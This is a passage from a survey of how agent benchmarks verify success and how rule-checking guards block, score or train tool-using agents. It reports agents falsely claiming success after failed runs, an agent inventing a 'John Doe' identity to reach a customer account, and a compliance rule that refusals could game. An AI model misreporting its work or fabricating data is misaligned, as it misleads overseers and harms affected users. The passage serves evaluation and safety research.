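A checker can also rely on a tool that misreports what it did. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found this in MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change, the software replies that the request was "executed successfully" but writes nothing. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent is not told. The checker treats the reply as evidence that the change happened. It does not read the new value from the record in any of the 150 tasks that require a change, so its success rate for these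 tasks measures how often the agent sent the right request.

The same audit found a precondition in tau2-bench that the software doesn't enforce. According to its description, a tool that adds data to a phone plan should work only on an active line, but that check is disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which the agent adds data to a suspended line and then reactivates the line. The checker passed every run at first, then failed every run after the researchers repaired the tool. The benchmark's own reference solutions never trigger the fault, and the study doesn't show how often real agents do.

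A check on the final state could not catch this error, because the simulated world allowed an action that its written rules forbid. A program that tested every action against a separate schema, as in the hidden-PDDL study, would have rejected the action.

None of these audits covers checkers for ordinary video games. A game's program usually enforces its own rules, but this removes only one of these sources of error.

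### Agents that claim success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (June 2026) compared agents' claims to have finished with programmatic verdicts on two benchmarks. Advani uses "false success" for a failed run in which the agent claims to have finished, so the term refers to an error in the agent's report, not in the checker's verdict.

The tau2-bench runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program searched each failed run's closing message for phrases that claim success or admit failure. People agreed with its labels 91.5% of the time on a sample of 200.

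| tau2-bench | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. Agents admitted failure in 44% of the failed runs, and the remaining 21% were unclear. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

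The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can also check and change things. That would support giving someone other than the agent a way to verify the result, but this is not the only way telecom differs from the other domains.

In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs and found that agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). Advani excluded successful runs, runs with no recorded status, and two agent designs that always recorded success, so 75.8% is not the rate of false claims across all AppWorld runs. The runs examined used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

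Both rates depend on the checkers. If a checker wrongly fails a run, an agent that correctly reports success is counted as making a false claim. The original airline tasks have known faults, so some of the tau2-bench cases may be errors of this kind.

Advani then tested whether a language model could detect false successes by reading the record of a run, and measured its performance by AUROC. For tau2-bench, this is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. For AppWorld, Advani compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure.

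| AUROC | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The two classifiers are simple statistical programs that use word frequencies or, in AppWorld, tool-call frequencies. Their scores are for tasks outside their training data. The tau2-bench judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two reasoning models, and giving judges the full task specification did not raise the best score. The judges seemed to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. In AppWorld, where they received only the list of calls, they seemed to treat long sequences of actions the same way.

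The comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no such examples. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their scores fell to 0.66–0.70, barely above the best judge. With 50–100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the score for logistic regression recovered to 0.79–0.83. The classifiers are therefore useful for monitoring a familiar system, but they are no better than the judges as a general test of success.

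Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures are not comparable because, based on the published precision and recall, false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect detector that flagged 10% of the judge's test runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes.

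### State checks, model judges and the agent's own report

| Source of the verdict | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State predicate | Facts in the final state | How the agent got there, and anything that no predicate describes |
| Model judge | The transcript or images of the run | Whether the claims in the transcript are true |
| Agent's own report | What the agent believes it did | Any mistake that the agent has not noticed |

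An agent's own report of success takes no extra work to obtain and is usually right when the agent usually succeeds. The tau2-bench runs included 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success, so about 7% of claims were false if every successful agent claimed success. But if an agent succeeded in only 10% of its runs and falsely claimed success in 36% of its failures, it would report success in 42% of its runs, and about three-quarters of those reports would be false.

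Model judges can assess things that a database does not record, such as whether an agent explained a refusal clearly, but they are a poor substitute for a program when checking final states. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge with a state check on 99 tau2-bench retail runs. The two agreed on 74% of runs, but because most runs passed, about 71% agreement would be expected by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The disagreements do not show which of the two was wrong, although the audits suggest that it could be either.

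A check of the final state can pass a run in which the agent did something wrong along the way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the tau-bench runs that the benchmark had passed. A trajectory constraint can catch such a violation if the record of the run contains the relevant events.

Some benchmarks now combine methods. In the March 2026 release of tau2-bench, 40 retail tasks have both a database check and written requirements for a model to judge. When verdicts conflict, Zhang and colleagues propose relying on the state for any requirement it can settle, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. They propose using the transcript only for what the state cannot show, such as whether the customer confirmed a refund first. If no available evidence can settle a requirement,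 as with the unscratched gem, the checker should mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a test.

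## Experiments that use specifications to block actions or to train agents

A program that can judge a finished run can also check each action before it happens and block any that would break a rule. Its verdicts can serve as a reward for training the model.

### A score for following a procedure

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez introduced in July 2026, uses one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training. The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step", so the rule that every search must be followed by a citation becomes G(search → F cite). Built-in predicates describe which tools the agent called, how often, in what order and with which arguments.

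Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

The weight depends on the kind of rule. In the vault game, four rules with AgentLTL's weights might be:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| The calls include `take`, `unlock`, `take` and `put`, in that order | 4 |
| The first `unlock` comes before the first `put` | 3 |
| The agent never calls `break_door` | 3 |
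| The agent calls `put` with the gem and the hall | 1.5 |

The total weight is 11.5, which gives these scores:

| Run | Violated weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the key and puts the gem in the hall | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the key but puts the gem down in the vault | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Uses the key but stops with the gem in hand | 8.5 | 0.26 |
| Breaks the door and puts the gem in the hall | 10 | 0.13 |

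The two middle runs fail in similar ways but have very different scores, because a missing `put` violates three overlapping rules. Of the three imperfect runs, the only one with a low violated weight leaves the gem in the vault. A high score therefore means that the agent mostly followed the procedure, even if it didn't reach the goal.

### Warnings and forced stops

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure involving loops, branches and lists. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as tool_a. Each task takes 2 to 50 tool calls, and software generated the task's rules from one correct run.

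Each model worked in three settings. In the first, the model ran freely and the program scored the run afterwards. In the second, the program blocked any call that violated a rule and warned the model, but allowed the call if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the program blocked violations and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. In all three, the program scored "eventually" rules only at the end of the run.

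| Compliance score | No blocking | Block and warn | Block, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking actions with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven models. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the same rules determine which actions are blocked and how compliance is scored. The share of correct final answers rose by only about two percentage points on average.

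The paper describes forced stopping as the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in its table of compliance scores it is the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi). It is the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B. Forced stopping can lower the score because a stopped agent never makes its remaining calls, and each missing call may violate more rules.

Compliance and correctness also differed without any blocking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Qwen3-Next had a much higher compliance score but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. Elkoussy and Perez found that models sometimes made calls together that the procedure put one after another. Whether such a violation matters depends on what the tools do. It often doesn't change the answer with arithmetic tools, but it might make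 a difference with hospital transfers.

### Training on the compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez then used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e^(−d),

where C is the compliance score, A measures whether the answer is correct, and d is the distance between the agent's calls and those of a correct run. A missing or extra call adds 1 to d, and a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. The 300 training examples were short versions of the procedures.

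| Test tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures left out of training (39 tasks) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the procedures left out of training, accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5, but this test was small, with correct answers rising from 3 to 18. The improvement on the full benchmark is stronger evidence, although many of its procedures resemble the training examples. The trained model also averaged 9.1 calls per task on that benchmark, down from 50.5 before training. It still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.

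The compliance score may not be the only cause of these gains, because the reward also measured whether the answer was correct and how far the run was from a correct one. The experiment tested only one small model.

In the vault game, with the goal counted as the correct answer, this reward would give 1 to the key plan, about 0.5 to a run that uses the key but leaves the gem in the vault, and about 0.3 to a run that breaks the door and delivers the gem. An agent would therefore earn more for a failed run that follows the rules than for a successful run that breaks them. That may suit an owner who cares about the door, but if the rule against breaking it were a mistake, training would still teach the agent to follow it. Elkoussy and Perez did not study how errors in the rules affect training.

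Another AgentLTL rule would make a poor reward on its own. It requires every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool output, which should stop a model from answering from memory. When asked where functions were defined in public code, Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, but none of its correct answers passed this rule. Telling models to answer only from retrieved evidence made more answers pass, but for the larger models most of those answers were refusals. A refusal passes because it contains no names to check, so a model trained on this rule alone could learn to refuse everything.

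### Rules learned from past runs

People don't have to write all the rules in advance. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, had one model, GPT-4.1, choose the actions and another, o3-mini, review completed runs and write rules for later ones. One rule in Minecraft was

G(agent_has_wooden_pickaxe → X(not craft_wooden_pickaxe)),

where X means "at the next step". It stops the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe. A program checks each proposed action against the rules and asks for another if one is violated.

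On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. However, the reviewing model wrote rules only for failed tasks, in up to two rounds, so those tasks got extra attempts. The 47% appears to come from single attempts. In that case, repeating the failed tasks up to twice without rules would have produced the same gain if each repeat had a 27% chance of success. The models ran with little randomness, which makes success by repetition less likely, but a fair comparison would give both agents the same number of attempts.

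In Minecraft, the agent had to mine a diamond, which first requires making a series of tools. The researchers tested two existing agent designs, InnerMonologue and SayCan, with five runs in each setting.

| Agent | Runs that found a diamond | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| InnerMonologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| InnerMonologue with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | – |
| SayCan with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |

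SayCan kept choosing to explore and never made a wooden tool. The learned rules blocked exploration until the agent had the right tools, which pushed it towards the goal.

The share of InnerMonologue's actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the program blocked another 15% as unsafe. If both percentages are shares of all proposed actions, the model still proposed nearly as many bad actions as before, and the program blocked most of them.

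LogicGuard drops a learned rule if the agent violates it too often. This is sensible for advice about pickaxes, which may be wrong, but it would be dangerous for a rule such as "never break the door", because an agent that kept trying to break the door would eventually cause the rule to be dropped. The design also allows fixed safety rules, but these experiments used only learned ones.

### Checking a whole plan before it runs

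An agent can make several permitted tool calls and only then discover that the rules forbid the next one it needs. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by verifying a plan before the agent makes any calls. A language model writes the plan as a small program with branches for different tool results.

In one example, an airline may cancel a booking only within 24 hours of purchase and only if the passenger has not yet flown. A model's plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it was purchased within the past 24 hours, without checking whether the passenger has flown. The verifier rejects the plan and reports to the model which rule the plan breaks.

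The verifier checks three properties:

1. Every tool call meets the tool's precondition.
2. The plan cannot get stuck partway.
3. Every path through the plan follows the airline's policies.

To check these, it works out what must be true at each step from the branches taken and the guarantees about each tool's results. It can also check that an agent will eventually read back every file it writes. A program that monitors one call at a time cannot enforce this partway through a run.

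The model has up to eight retries to fix a rejected plan. During the run, a separate program checks every call against the same rules, since the agent may depart from the plan or the plan may be only partly verified. If the program blocks a call, the agent can check the remaining steps of the plan for another way to proceed.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed and, in brackets, the share completed without breaking a rule. Soteria's runs broke no rules, so its two figures are the same.

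| | Airline, unguarded | Airline, Soteria | Retail, unguarded | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, unguarded | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% (52%) | 88% | 53.5% (46.5%) | 90.4% | 30.2% (11.6%) | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% (30%) | 70% | 38.6% (31.6%) | 56.1% | 16.3% (4.7%) | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% (28%) | 62% | 37.7% (34.2%) | 45.6% | 14.0% (2.3%) | 16.3% |
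| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% (34%) | 60% | 27.2% (20.2%) | 35.1% | 11.6% (2.3%) | 11.6% |

Every model completed more airline and retail tasks with Soteria than without it, even when the total without it includes tasks in which the model broke rules. On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria (8 instead of 13 for Opus, 4 instead of 7 for Haiku), but more of the tasks they completed had no violation.

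The researchers judged the runs by the same rules that Soteria enforced, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The perfect record on violations therefore shows that the blocking program worked, but not that the rules captured everything in the written policies.

Soteria also did better than simpler guards, including AgentSpec. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the agent to ask the user to confirm before a bank transfer to someone outside the family. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. In He and colleagues' comparison, Opus completed 52% of the airline tasks without a violation when unguarded, 56% with AgentSpec and 88% with Soteria.

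To see which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Completed (without a violation) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% (44%) | 58% (32%) |
| Plus verification | 56% (46%) | 56% (32%) |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 54% (50%) | 62% (38%) |
| Plus blocking | 60% (60%) | 62% (62%) |

Verification alone made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from blocking. But the experiment did not include blocking with an unverified plan, so the verified plan may have helped agents recover after an action was blocked. Each of the 50 tasks was attempted only once, so a difference of two percentage points is one task.

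Planning again after every customer message is expensive. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without the guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### When a blocked agent can recover

Suppose an unguarded agent completes a share S of its tasks safely and a share U unsafely. A guard catches a share b of the unsafe completions, and the agent recovers from a share r of those and finishes safely. The guard also wrongly stops a share q of the runs that would have been safe. If it doesn't affect runs that would have failed anyway, then

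safe completions after blocking = S(1 − q) + U·b·r,

unsafe completions after blocking = U(1 − b).

Blocking therefore increases safe completions only if U·b·r exceeds S·q. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), blocking can only turn violations into unfinished tasks. That may still be worthwhile, because an unfinished task is often better than a harmful one.

Adding blocking to Soteria with Gemini 3 Flash left the completion rate at 62% but raised the rate of safe completions from 38% to 62%. The same result would occur if the guard caught every violation and the agent always recovered. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a much weaker effect for an agent that operates a computer, using another language model as the guard instead of a formal specification. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, but safe completions stayed at 62.2%. With the guard, one unsafe run became safe and another stopped,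 but the guard also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

An agent can recover from a blocked action only if another permitted route leads to the goal. If a program blocks `break_door` in the vault game, for example, the hero can still fetch the key. But if the owner has lost the key, no permitted route remains, and the best the agent can do is stop and report the problem.

A block can also come too late. If an airline agent cancels a customer's flight and then tries to make a replacement booking that the rules forbid, blocking the booking leaves the customer without a flight. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can cause harm. Plan verification is most useful in such cases because it can find the conflict before the agent cancels the flight.

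The agent also has to find a permitted way to complete the task, and software can help. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Does blocking lower the rate of safe success?

Dantas and colleagues also report that when a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this gap the "verifier tax" and suggest that agents look for other unsafe routes when the first is blocked.

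The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small models on the original tau-bench. In the guarded design, the same model planned, acted and then checked each action against the written policy, so the checker was a language model rather than a formal specification. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway.

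| Completed (without a violation) | Unguarded | Planner and checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe completions were just as rare without the checker, so blocking did not cause the low rates. Blocking also turned few violations into unfinished tasks, since most of the unsafe completions remained. The clearest drawback was that guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as unguarded ones.

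The main violation was inventing data. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. Sah and colleagues found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. They propose a simple program that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it, which would be more reliable than asking a model to notice invented data.

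The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks and is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the checker stopped nearly all violating calls, unsafe completions should have fallen sharply, but they fell only from 21.2% to 20.9%. Accepting the last proposal after three rejections can't explain this, because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 guarded runs. The checker may have missed most of the invented data that the later audit counted.

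Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low", the lowest of their four levels, because it comes from one study in a narrow setting with no confidence interval for the main figures. On their scale, this rating means the true figures are likely to be substantially different. They summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but Sah and colleagues' own table shows no such reduction.

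### Legal moves and good moves

Blocking illegal moves does not make an agent good at choosing among the legal ones. Lucca (2026) tested this in *Legal Is Not Good* with hexfolk, a two-player strategy game written in November 2026, too recently for the models to have seen it in training. Players move units, capture cities and spend money. They can take several actions in a turn and choose when to end it.

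About 98% of moves were invalid when two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, wrote them freely, but none were when the models had to choose from a numbered list of legal moves. Each model then played 50 games against a program that chose legal moves at random.

| Choosing from legal moves | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 37 | 8 |
| Ministral 3B | 1 | 47 | 2 |

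Both models also lost all 50 games against a program that followed a few simple priorities.

One reason seems to be that the models ended their turns too early. Llama took an average of 0.9 actions per turn before ending it and Ministral took 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player. Ending a turn is always legal, so a rule against illegal moves did not discourage it. But short turns do not fully explain the results, because a Qwen model took about as many actions as the random player and still did not beat it.

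"End turn" was always last in the list of moves, so Lucca repeated the test with the moves in random order, using two models run on a local computer. Neither did significantly better against the random player, and both ended their turns more often.

Restricting the moves still helped Llama, which won 41 of 50 games against an unrestricted copy of itself, mainly because that copy hardly acted. Two models designed to choose between options rather than write text also beat the random player under the same restriction, one of them in all 50 games. Lucca tested no frontier models, so the results don't show how well those would choose moves.

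Preventing a stronger model from making illegal moves can be enough to change who wins. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the same model write a program that checks whether a move is legal, and revise it whenever the game showed it was wrong. If the program rejected a move during play, the model received a warning and tried again.

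The programs made no errors in test runs of 145 games. With their help, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against an unassisted copy of itself. Flash could evidently choose good moves in many of these games once it stopped making illegal ones, but the small models in hexfolk could not.
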